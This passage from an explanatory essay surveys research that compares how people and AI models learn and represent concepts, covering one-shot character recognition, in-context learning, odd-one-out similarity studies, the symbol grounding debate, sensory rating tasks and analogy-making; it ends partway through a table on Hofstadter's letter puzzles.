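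The model's designers built in the prior that characters consist of strokes. The model learned its other priors, the typical movements and amounts of variation, from 964 characters in 30 alphabets. None of those characters appeared in the tests.

In the one-shot test, a person or program sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, in someone else's handwriting.

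| Learner | Errors |
|---|---|
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Network trained to compare pairs of images | 8.0% |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% |
| Direct comparison of the shapes, without learning | 38.8% |
| Guessing | 95% |

The 40 participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so 4.5% is an upper limit on their error rate, and the model did not really beat them. More tellingly, the model needed little background training. When the researchers trained it on five alphabets instead of 30, it still made only about 4% errors, while the standard network's errors rose to between 22% and 24%. Removing parts of the model raised its error rate to 11% without the learned expectations about how examples vary, and to 14% when it could use only one stroke per character.

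The researchers also tested whether the model could draw new examples of a character after seeing it once. Nine people did the same task, and judges tried to pick out the model's set. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and only 3 of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance. When the people and the model invented characters instead, judges were right 49% of the time for characters meant to fit an unfamiliar alphabet and 51% for characters invented freely. Judges did better, at 59%, when they watched films of the characters being drawn, so the order and direction of the model's strokes were less convincing than its finished characters.

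*Diffusion Models as Artists*, a 2023 study of machine drawing, points out that fooling the judges in this drawing test doesn't show that a machine's drawings are as varied as people's. It adds that Omniglot's contributors were told to copy each character as accurately as possible, which left them little room for invention. The model also lacked some of what people understand about characters, such as symmetry, parallel lines and the fact that the bar across a 7 is optional.

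Most later work took up only part of the challenge. In their progress report *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) complained that researchers had mostly moved to an easier version of the one-shot test, in which the 20 characters come from different alphabets. One popular type of network had an error rate of 4.0% on the easier version, after training on a larger set of characters, and 13.7% on the original. By then, no new system had attempted all five tasks: recognition, working out the strokes, and the three kinds of drawing. In 2021, *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* still listed the 2015 model as the best on the hardest version of the recognition test.

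*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning* (Zou and Kurtz, 2024) describes the broadest later attempt among these systems. Its program has no previous training and divides the ink of a single character into about ten blobs, whose positions and shapes serve as a prototype. Judges could not reliably tell the program's drawings from people's (they were right 52% of the time). However, its error rate on the original one-shot test was 29%, and Zou and Kurtz left out the task of working out a character's strokes. A machine can evidently draw a convincing character without being good at recognizing other drawings of the same character.

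### Meta-learning and in-context learning

Neural networks came to learn from few examples mainly through meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning problems. In one problem, the network might see one image of each of 20 characters and have to identify which of them a further image matches. The next problem uses different characters, so memorising the earlier answer doesn't help. The network improves only by getting better at learning new characters.

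Lake, Jagadish and Jiang distinguish two forms of meta-learning. In one, the network's weights change a little for each new problem. In the other, the weights stay fixed after training and the examples are part of the network's input. The network then learns only in the sense that the examples change its activity, and therefore its answer, while they are in the input.

A large language model does the second kind of learning without anyone setting up separate problems. Given "one: uno, two: dos, three:", it will answer "tres", although nothing in the prompt mentions Spanish or translation. Learning a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. Training on ordinary text presumably gives the model plenty of practice at this. Such text is full of lists, tables and repeated patterns, and a network predicts the next item better if it identifies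 what the earlier ones have in common.

Lepori and colleagues investigated how this happens inside five language models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. They gave each model four members of a category, such as birds or prime numbers. The models then raised the probability of other members much more than that of outsiders. The researchers measured how the first three words changed the network's internal activity at the fourth, and found that they could predict much of the change in two steps:

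1. Represent each of the four words as a list of numbers, as the network does, and average them.
2. Multiply the average by a fixed table of numbers, which strengthens some features and weakens others.

The same table worked for categories that the researchers had not used to calculate it. A more flexible formula, which could treat each set of examples differently, did no better. So these models seem to form something like a prototype, rather than test thousands of rules one by one as Tenenbaum's model does. The table acts as a prior by emphasising the features that usually matter when words belong together. Being a bird, for instance, usually matters more than having a vowel as the second letter.

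A simple average can't explain why the order of the words also had a large effect, and the models were small. The models had probably already learned the categories, so they were identifying which known concept was meant rather than forming a new one. The same is true of people in the number game, who had learned about powers of two at school.

Meta-learning also allows researchers to give a network priors of their choice. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang trained a network on 100,000 number games that they had generated from Tenenbaum's model, until it gave almost exactly the same answers as the model. They then trained it further on people's answers to 178 sets of examples. On sets it had not seen, its predictions correlated with people's at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for Tenenbaum's model. An identical network that had trained only on the human answers reached 0.54. Priors helped the network as well,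 and it did best when it could depart from them. (Lake and Baroni had used a related method in 2023 to teach a network to combine made-up words.)

A language model can write the practice problems. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, a 2025 study, used about 10,000 category-learning problems generated this way. A network trained on these problems then had difficulty with the same kinds of category that people do. This suggests that the text a language model learns from contains a good deal of information about which categories to expect.

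### People and models with the same examples

Direct comparisons between people and AI models have had mixed results. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, the same 255 sets of numbers that people had seen. With one example, such as 10, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared a mathematical property with it, while o1-mini accepted little except 10 itself. With four examples, o1-mini's answers matched the predictions of Tenenbaum's model about as closely as people's did.

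Bazigaran and Sohn found that o1-mini's answers best fitted a learner that ignores priors and chooses the single hypothesis with the highest likelihood. This explains its caution. Given the example 10, the narrowest hypothesis that fits is an interval containing only 10, which has a likelihood of 1. Any broader rule has a lower likelihood, so a learner that ignores how plausible each rule is has no reason to generalise.

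But the model might have had suitable hypotheses and not used them. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility with five language models in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*. People who see 93, 43, 83 and 53 conclude that the numbers end in 3, not just that they are odd. When asked directly, the models showed no strong preference for the narrower rule. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, GPT-4o's answers came very close to people's. Gaps in the models' knowledge of numbers did not explain their earlier failure. Asking directly therefore underestimated the competence of at least GPT-4o, though people don't need the list.

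*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model generates a few hypotheses, each in English and as a short computer program, and a separate procedure weighs them with Bayes' rule as each example arrives. The system reproduced a human weakness, letting the order of the examples affect its conclusion. People who see 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 in that order tend to settle early on "numbers around 30" and stick with it. If 31 comes near the end, they tend to settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. On 250 puzzles about transforming lists of numbers, the system considered only five hypotheses at a time but predicted people's accuracy better than an older program that searched through 500,000. The language model alone did not solve these puzzles or match people.

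In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) used an experiment in which people learn an invented word, "wudsy", for a concept that neither they nor the models already have a word for. It might mean "blue or small, but not both", or "the same shape as a yellow object". The learner sees up to five objects at a time, says which are wudsy, and then finds out the right answers. People saw pictures of the objects, while the models read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle". Across four experiments, language models predicted people's behaviour at least as well as the best Bayesian models, which have "and", "or" and "not" built in. The language models also made different predictions about which rules people infer, so they were not just doing the Bayesian calculation in another form. This is the best evidence here that a network can acquire humanlike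 priors for logical rules without a programmer supplying them.

Models matched people less closely when the tests used pictures. Tür and colleagues generated images of 90 objects, 30 of them unlike anything real, gave each a made-up name, and altered the images step by step. Thirty people and five models that handle both images and text saw an object with its name, then rated whether an altered version could have the same name. Changes of shape affected both groups' ratings more than changes of texture did, but the models extended the names to objects that people rejected. In a related test, the models also tended to reject a new name for a familiar object, such as "blomwich" for a chair. Tür and colleagues compare this to children's expectation that an object has only one name.

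*Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) found similarly mixed results with artificial languages. GPT-4o and o3-mini progressed much as people did on one kind of grammar, but not on rules for word endings. The commercial models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may not fail in the same ways.

### Whether training data count as examples

Many critics would say none of these models has learned a concept from a few examples, because each had already trained on an enormous amount of text. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. That is between 100 billion and a trillion words.

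One reply is that people don't start from nothing either. Evolution shaped their brains, and upbringing gave them years of experience before any experiment began. Lake and colleagues wrote in 2019 that people "never learn anything from scratch", but they concluded that researchers should give machines the kinds of expectations people have, and then train them on five alphabets instead of 30 or more.

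As the reply says, nobody learns from a few examples alone, but this doesn't eliminate the gap. The 100 million words already include the verbal part of a child's upbringing. They leave out the large amount that the child sees, hears and touches, about 52,000 hours of experience by age 13 at 4,000 waking hours a year. Evolution's contribution is harder to compare with text, but it has to pass through the genome, whose three billion base pairs can hold at most about 750 megabytes, far less than a trillion words take up. Evolution may have supplied a very good way of learning and some general expectations about objects and people, but certainly not the concept of powers of two, and it can't have supplied an amount of information comparable to that text.

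The amount of data a machine needs also depends on how it learns. The 2025 study *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* trained networks from scratch on roughly as much child-directed speech as a child hears. The networks repeatedly practised using a new word after seeing it in a few sentences, and became about as good at this as a language model trained on vastly more text. Learning words from a few examples therefore does not in itself require training on a trillion words, although children manage it without such targeted practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that, across a wider range of language tasks, systems with child-sized training sets rarely match those with large ones.

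Other researchers use recordings of what children see and hear. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026), models learned to connect the words in such recordings with the images. The nouns they learned formed more coherent groups than expected by chance in 9 of 10 categories from a standard vocabulary checklist. However, the part of the model that processes images started with existing representations, which the researchers kept fixed.

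Current language models often pass Mitchell's test of learning from a handful of examples if only the examples in the prompt count, but they fail by a wide margin if their training data count as well. The critics have the stronger case on whether machines learn in a humanlike way.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks the difference between children and AI goes beyond quantity, and she contrasts the two in several works, including her 2026 essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*. She has long argued that children learn as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and testing them with experiments, whereas language models mainly pass on what people have already found out. A child who drops a spoon from a high chair again and again is choosing the next example, and a well-chosen example can rule out far more hypotheses than a random one.

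This is a good objection to training on text alone, but machines can also choose their examples. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested their combination of a language model and Bayes' rule on Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule. The program picks the arrangement whose result should give the most information about which hypotheses are true. After seven rounds, it predicted people's judgements of new arrangements better than a language model alone or a Bayesian program written for the game. Reasoning models may not need a separate procedure like this. In *Reason to Play* (2026), people learned unfamiliar video games by playing them, and the leading reasoning models behaved more like these players than any other system tested, including a Bayesian one. The models explored new games in a fairly humanlike way, but they had already been trained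 on far more text than any player had read.

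## Everyday concepts in people and in models

Having a concept involves recognising new examples of it and knowing how it relates to other concepts. A robin and a toy kite both fly, but most people would say the robin has more in common with a penguin. A language model could in principle write well about robins while relating them to other things differently than people do, so researchers have looked for ways to compare how models and people relate large sets of everyday concepts.

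### The odd-one-out task

One way to study people's concepts is to show someone three objects and ask which is least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), a paper on analysing the answers, uses the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Anyone who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car more alike, presumably because both are man-made. The third object can affect how people compare the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which people might pair if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

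Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave this task to two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received the name and a short description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The 1,854 common objects can form more than a billion sets of three. Each model judged about 4.7 million of these sets, the same ones that 12,340 people had judged online.

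The researchers then looked for a small number of dimensions that could account for the choices. The method gives every object a weight of zero or more on each dimension and adjusts the weights until they predict the choices as well as possible:

similarity of two objects = the sum, over all dimensions, of one object's weight × the other's

chance of pairing them = exp(their similarity) ÷ the sum of exp(similarity) for all three possible pairs

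Suppose a tomato, milk and wine each have a weight of 1.5 on a food dimension, milk and wine also have 1.5 on a drink dimension, and a table has zero on both. Among the tomato, milk and table, the tomato and milk have a similarity of 2.25 and the other pairs have zero, so the chance that someone pairs the tomato with the milk is 9.49 ÷ 11.49, or about 0.83. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 4.5 and that chance drops to 0.09, so the same weights explain why people would usually pair the tomato with the milk in the first set but rarely in the second.

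Researchers name the dimensions after the method has produced them, by looking at the objects with the highest weights. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the 66 dimensions that people's choices had yielded, including "animal-related", "food-related", "red", "tubular" and "long or thin". Du and colleagues chose to keep 66 for each model too, so the equal numbers are not a finding, although predictions had stopped improving at about 60 dimensions for both models and people.

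| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the dimensions predicted (chance: 33%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest possible score, since answers vary on repetition | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects that the dimensions put in the right category (chance: about 10%) | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that resemble a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

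The models' choices were therefore far from random, and objects such as animals, foods and vehicles formed groups even though no one had asked the models to categorize them. The count of matching dimensions is generous, because Du and colleagues counted a match whenever the weights on two dimensions had a correlation above 0.4, and dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variation.

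Unlike people, ChatGPT-3.5 had no dimensions for colour or shape. It might group objects because they were protective where people grouped them because they were red. It also divided objects into finer categories than people did, separating wild animals from livestock and frozen treats from hot drinks. Gemini had dimensions for roundness and crowding but none for red or black. Part of ChatGPT-3.5's difficulty came from the test, because people saw photographs of particular objects while the model read general descriptions. When the researchers gave language models descriptions of the actual photographs, the models' answers became more like people's.

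*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the representations inside a newer text model, LLaMA3-70B, to predict the human choices. These predictions were also less accurate than people's agreement with one another would allow, and the representations differed from people's judgements on visual dimensions.

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. They estimated how each photograph would score on each dimension, then checked whether photographs with similar scores produced similar brain activity. By this measure, ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as those from people's own choices, and Gemini's about 85% as well. When they instead used the dimensions to predict activity at each point in the brain, the figures rose to 90% and nearly 100%. The match was closest in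 areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. AlphaGalileo (2025) reported a related finding by Adrien Doerig and colleagues that language models can predict how the brain responds to what people see.

These results show that the models make many of the same distinctions as the brain's visual areas. They are weaker evidence that models and brains process those distinctions in the same way, because any reasonable set of categories would separate faces from landscapes, and that alone would produce some agreement with the scans.

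### Compression and typicality

Sorting things into the right groups doesn't show how each group is structured internally. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined both grouping and internal structure in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, using classic data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, including Rosch's ratings from the 1970s of how typical each item is. They studied more than 40 models with between 300 million and 72 billion weights. They couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude because they needed access to the models' internal numbers.

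Shani and colleagues treated each model's numbers for a word as a point in a space and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the points into as many groups as there were human categories. They scored the overlap between these groups and the human categories from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match). The average was about 0.55 at each model's best layer, so the groups resembled the human categories but were far from identical. Larger models did not consistently score higher. BERT, an older Google model with only 340 million weights, reached 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe, simple methods that predate modern language models, came close to the newer models.

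To compare how efficiently people and models categorise, the researchers adapted a formula from Shannon's theory of information. A category saves effort by letting someone treat different things alike, but it loses information about how they differ. The formula adds up both costs, and a lower total is better:

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. With n items,

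complexity = log₂ n − (1/n) × the sum, over all categories, of size × log₂ size

Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category. The number β sets how much distortion matters, and Shani and colleagues set it to 1.

For example, suppose that a model places four birds along a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the penguin at 5 and the ostrich at 6:

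| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Robin with sparrow, penguin with ostrich | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Each bird separately | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The best arrangement has two groups, but the English word "birds" puts all four in one group, which has the worst score in the table. Shani and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where the groups from every model had a lower L than the human categories. They concluded that language models compress aggressively, while people accept inefficient categories because they preserve detail useful for reasoning.

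The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. K-means reduces the squared distance between items and the centre of their group, which is what the distortion term measures. Nobody designed the human categories to minimise distances in a network, so they were almost bound to score worse. People call a penguin a bird because of its ancestry and anatomy, which a formula based on distance does not take into account. The researchers also found no correlation between a model's L and its performance on a general knowledge test.

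The researchers also tested whether the models' spaces reflect people's sense of typicality. If they do, the point for "robin" should lie closer to the point for "bird" than the point for "penguin" does. The researchers ranked all the items by closeness to their category and compared the ranking with people's ratings. The correlation was below 0.15 for most models of the kind behind today's chatbots and 0.38 for BERT. The layer where words enter the network reflected typicality better than the layers that were best at separating categories.

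Shani and colleagues found rough human categories in the models, but not the gradation that prototype theory describes. They looked for gradation only in how close items were to the category's name, such as "bird", and did not ask the models how typical each item was. A model could place typical birds close to an average bird without placing them close to the word "bird", and it might use information about typicality that does not show up as a simple distance. Du and colleagues compared similarities calculated from models' odd-one-out choices with those calculated from internal distances. For Qwen2-VL, which handles images and text, the similarities from choices had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, but those from distances had only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. Distances can therefore seriously underestimate how humanlike some models' judgements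 are.

### The argument that concepts need senses and a body

Many critics think that comparisons of this kind miss the main problem. A language model may put robins near penguins, but it has never seen, heard or touched a bird. Grounding is the connection between a concept and perception, action or feeling, and the critics argue that nothing can have concepts without it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

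1. A language model learns only from text, so it learns only how words relate to other words.
2. Relations among words can't give any word its meaning. At least some words must connect to something outside language.
3. A representation without meaning is not a concept.
4. Therefore, a language model has no concepts.

The classic defence of premise 2 is *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words. Each symbol the learner looks up leads only to more symbols, never to what any of them means. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be hard but perhaps possible, because the learner could rely on a language and a world they already know, as codebreakers do when they decipher ancient scripts. Harnad thought that learning it this way as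 a first language would be impossible, even with access to all of Chinese literature.

Harnad was extending an earlier argument by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined following rules for answering Chinese questions without understanding any Chinese. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's objection covered only programs that manipulate symbols by rule, whereas Searle's also covered neural networks. Harnad even included neural networks in his solution, since a network could learn to pick out horses and stripes from sensory input and attach a name to each. Someone who had learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience, and who knew that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could then recognise a zebra on first sight. Only some words therefore need direct grounding. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) turned this into the problem of finding the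 smallest set of words in a dictionary from which definitions can supply all the others.

Text-only language models don't fit neatly into Harnad's division, because they are neural networks, but their input is words. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the objection to these models. They argued that a system can never learn meaning from form alone. They defined form as the words themselves and meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. They imagined an octopus that learns to use English by eavesdropping on two people on land. It could use the word "coconut" correctly in a conversation, but it wouldn't know which object to look for if it had to find one.

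Premise 1 is true of models such as GPT-3.5 but no longer of most leading models, which have also learned from images. *Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, so its argument doesn't cover a model that has learned to connect the word "coconut" with pictures of coconuts. Such a model also partly meets Harnad's requirement, because it has learned which visual features go with a name.

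Premise 2 is the most disputed. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that a concept gets most of its meaning from its role among other concepts. Nobody can point to justice, and "aphid-sized accordion" makes sense although no such thing exists. Even concrete words get their meaning this way. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people immediately understood that they could buy stamps with them.

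Piantadosi and Hill then argue that text can reveal such roles, because people's concepts helped produce it. Similarly, an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, because gravity produced them. They cite studies in which models trained only on text recovered much of the structure of colour, such as which colours are close to each other. Other researchers have matched the word representations of two languages well enough to translate between them, without being given any pairs of words with the same meaning.

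That last result makes learning from Harnad's dictionary look less hopeless. The relations among words in one language are distinctive enough to show which words in another correspond to them, so a learner with one grounded language could use them to learn much of a second. This doesn't solve the problem of learning a first language, when the learner has nothing to match the pattern with. A learner with only text, like the octopus, still couldn't pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill accept this, but they treat reference, the link between a word and the things it applies to, as one optional part of a concept's role. A person who doesn't know that water is H₂O couldn't pick it out by its chemistry but still has a concept of water.

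This is a good reply to the claim that relations among words carry no meaning at all, but it still requires more of a model than similarities that match people's. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that theories of conceptual role traditionally also require sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. A system might place "stamp" near "letter" without being able to infer that an unstamped letter may not arrive.

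Another reply is that concepts need reference, but each speaker doesn't have to establish it independently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that has used his name since his lifetime. A language model trained on that community's writing might inherit the reference. Kripke applied the same idea to Gödel. It is unclear, however, whether a model belongs to the community or only contains a record of it. A book also contains Peano's name, and Harnad used books as his example of symbols that mean something only to a reader. But a model, unlike a book, can use the name in new sentences and respond to corrections, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

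The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbols supports a stronger version of the argument. It holds that thinking of a bird partly re-enacts the experience of seeing and hearing birds. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes Barsalou's objection that anyone who thinks the mind stores concepts as arbitrary symbols, with no trace of the senses, has to explain how experiences get translated into those symbols. If perceptual re-enactment is part of what a concept is, a language model would need some internal way of simulating experience, and adding a few labelled pictures would not be enough.

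Evidence suggests that action words activate parts of the brain that control movement, but this doesn't show that every concept must work the way people's do. People who have been blind from birth respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do, so a person can have a concept without the sense that seems most relevant to it. But blind people still have touch, hearing and bodies, so their case can't show that a system with no senses at all could have concepts.

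Harnad wrote that grounding is a problem only for models of the mind, not for AI in general, because a program can be useful even if its symbols mean nothing to it. The Dartmouth proposal aimed for more than usefulness, but it treated the senses as only one source of abstractions and didn't require them. The claim that text alone leaves a gap in humanlike concepts is weaker than the conclusion in step 4, and researchers can test it by checking whether models fall short on the concepts that depend most on the senses and the body.

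### Ratings of senses and movements

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Seven scales covered properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as whether "flower" is pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine. Six measured how much people experience a flower through each sense, including sensations inside the body. Five measured how much they experience it by using a part of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

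For each scale, the researchers compared a model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse:

| Model | General scales | Senses | Movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
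| PaLM | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

All four models therefore did best on the ratings that depended least on the body. Differences in how concrete the words were did not explain this. Memorisation does not seem to explain it either. The human ratings are public and some may have been in the training data, but the sensory ratings are just as public as the others.

Even so, on the scales for touch and for hand movements, GPT-4 agreed with individual people more closely than they agreed with each other. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system without a body knows nothing about bodily experience. Agreement between individuals is a somewhat lenient standard, because one person's ratings are erratic and a model's are probably closer to an average opinion, but the other three models had the same advantage and failed to meet it.

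Xu and colleagues think that training on images helped the newer models. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from both images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision, and how closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26%. The newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive, though a general increase in ability would not obviously favour the visual scales.

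### Descriptions of abstract concepts

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found that abstract concepts are not easier for language models than concrete ones, even though people cannot see or touch abstract things either. The study gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, a task that psychologists use with people: read a word such as "justice" and list the properties, situations or associations that come to mind.

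In the main experiment, the models listed four items for each of 293 abstract nouns, and did this ten times. Another language model sorted each item into one of four classes: senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social matters, or associations with other words. The researchers calculated the share of each word's items in each class. They then measured whether the words that led people to list feelings also led the models to do so, and likewise for the other classes.

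The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while the researchers estimated that two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a further experiment with 236 words and a different set of classes, the models' correlation with people was at most 0.33, compared with 0.91 between groups of people. The models listed too many verbal associations and too few feelings. Larger models did not do reliably better.

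The human figures look extremely high partly because they are averages over many people. Any one person's four items would match the group's average much less well. But random variation can't explain most of the gap, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. The sorting doesn't explain it either, because the average correlation rose by only 0.014 when people re-sorted the answers of three models.

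The same models came much closer to people when the researchers asked for ratings. The models rated how strongly each of 751 nouns related to 14 subjects, including colour, emotion, morality and time. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with about 0.89 between people. Larger models did better on this task.

The two tests disagree because only one of them tells the model which aspect of a concept to consider. When asked about "justice" and emotion, the model only has to judge how strong the connection is, but when asked for whatever comes to mind, it also has to choose what to list. A person might list a courtroom, anger at being cheated, a judge and fairness, which is one item from each class. A model might list fairness, law, equality and a courtroom, which is three verbal associations and one thing to see. Both lists are sensible, and the model may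 know that justice is connected to anger, but its list is 75% verbal and 0% feelings.

Chlapanis and colleagues similarly conclude that the models have the information and can use it when asked, but don't bring it up unprompted as people do. They also found features inside two smaller models that track several of the human dimensions. They attribute the models' more verbal answers to training on text prediction, which rewards learning which words go together. A person who hears "justice" can also draw on memories of being treated unfairly. Listing tasks may therefore reveal more about what a speaker mentions first, and ratings more about what the speaker knows. GPT-4o needed similar prompting in the number experiments.

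*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that three ways of measuring how concepts relate gave much the same structure in people but not in a language model. The methods were listing features, choosing the odd one out and rating pairs directly. Similarities from the model's feature lists accounted for 78% to 89% of the variation in the human measures, but those from its ratings of pairs accounted for only 14% to 51%. Models therefore don't always look more humanlike when they give ratings, and no single test of this kind can establish what a model's concepts are like.

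Models can also connect an abstract idea with particular situations. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, trained simple detectors on the internal activity of six small models while the models read general descriptions of ten values, such as curiosity. The detectors also responded to stories that showed the same value without naming it, such as one about children who spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic. When the researchers strengthened the activity linked to a value, the models changed their judgements about the stories and their choices in imagined dilemmas. This goes beyond matching one definition with another, but the stories were also text, so a critic who accepts premise 2 would not count it as grounding.

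### Learning from images, video and action

If models' concepts differ from people's because models lack experience, models with more experience should have more humanlike concepts. There is fairly consistent evidence that images help with things people can see. Gemini Pro Vision's dimensions resembled people's more than ChatGPT-3.5's did, and GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on visual scales. Images have helped much less with abstract words. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which training with images brought models closer to people on pairs of concrete words but hardly at all on pairs of abstract ones. In Chlapanis and colleagues' own experiments, the leading models still listed few feelings, although they can process images.

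More input doesn't automatically produce better concepts. Gemini's training included video, yet in Xu and colleagues' test it matched people on none of the eleven scales for senses and movements, and current models still do poorly on some puzzles presented as images. Someone watching a person pick a flower sees what the hands do but doesn't feel the stem resist or learn how hard to pull. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that to reach the most humanlike understanding, a machine may need both an environment similar to ours and the ability to act in it.

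None of these comparisons included a model that had learned by controlling a robot. Such a model would be a good test of Barsalou's view. If acting contributes something that text and video can't, the model should improve most on the movement scales, just as GPT-4 improved most on the visual ones. If it improved equally on everything, or not at all, the body would seem less important to concepts than the critics believe.

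## Analogy

An analogy carries a relation from one case to another. Someone who completes "dog is to doghouse as chicken is to..." with "chicken coop" has noticed that a dog lives in a doghouse and looked for the place where a chicken lives. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford et al., 2026) points out that young children tend to say "egg" when such questions are hard for them. Eggs and chickens go together, but an egg is not where a chicken lives. A system that knows only which things go together could do well on many similarity tests and still answer "egg".

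### Structure mapping

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure mapping, the best-known theory of how people make analogies. A problem that psychologists often use shows how it works. A doctor wants to destroy a tumour with radiation, but a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. People rarely find the solution unaided, but they find it more often after reading about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A whole army on one road would set off the mines there, so the general sends small groups along several roads at once.

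On Gentner's theory, the reader does roughly the following:

1. Describe each story in terms of its objects, their properties, the relations between them, and the relations between those relations, such as one event causing another.
2. Match the relations that both stories contain. In each, a large force could destroy a target, and its size would cause damage on the way.
3. Pair the objects that play the same part: the army with the radiation, the fortress with the tumour, the general with the doctor. Their other properties don't matter, so soldiers needn't resemble rays.
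4. Prefer matches that form a connected system, especially a chain of causes, over a larger number of isolated ones.
5. Carry over whatever the second story lacks. The general divided the army, so the doctor should aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

Because of step 4, a story about another doctor and another tumour may be less useful than one about a fortress, even though the doctor story shares more objects with the problem.

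The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that structure-mapping theory does not explain how people arrive at the descriptions it compares. Anyone who describes both an army and a ray as "a large force" has already seen most of the analogy. Programmers usually wrote such descriptions for programs based on the theory, much as Winston's arch program was given its descriptions of blocks.

### What xyz becomes

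Hofstadter thinks people extend all concepts to new cases by analogy. For example, someone asked in the 1980s to name Britain's first lady might have said Denis Thatcher. The term normally means a president's wife, but Denis was the husband of the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. The answer replaces "president" with "prime minister" and "wife" with "husband", but keeps the relation of being married to the country's leader. Hofstadter calls this kind of replacement a conceptual slippage.

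Douglas Hofstadter invented a set of letter puzzles to study slippage without the complications of politics or medicine. If abc changes to abd, how would you change ijk in the same way? Most people say ijl, because they think the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. But ijd also fits, if the rule is to change the last letter to d.

With xyz the usual rule fails, because nothing comes after z. Several answers are defensible:

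| Answer | What "the same way" means |
|---|---|
| xyd | Change the last letter to d |
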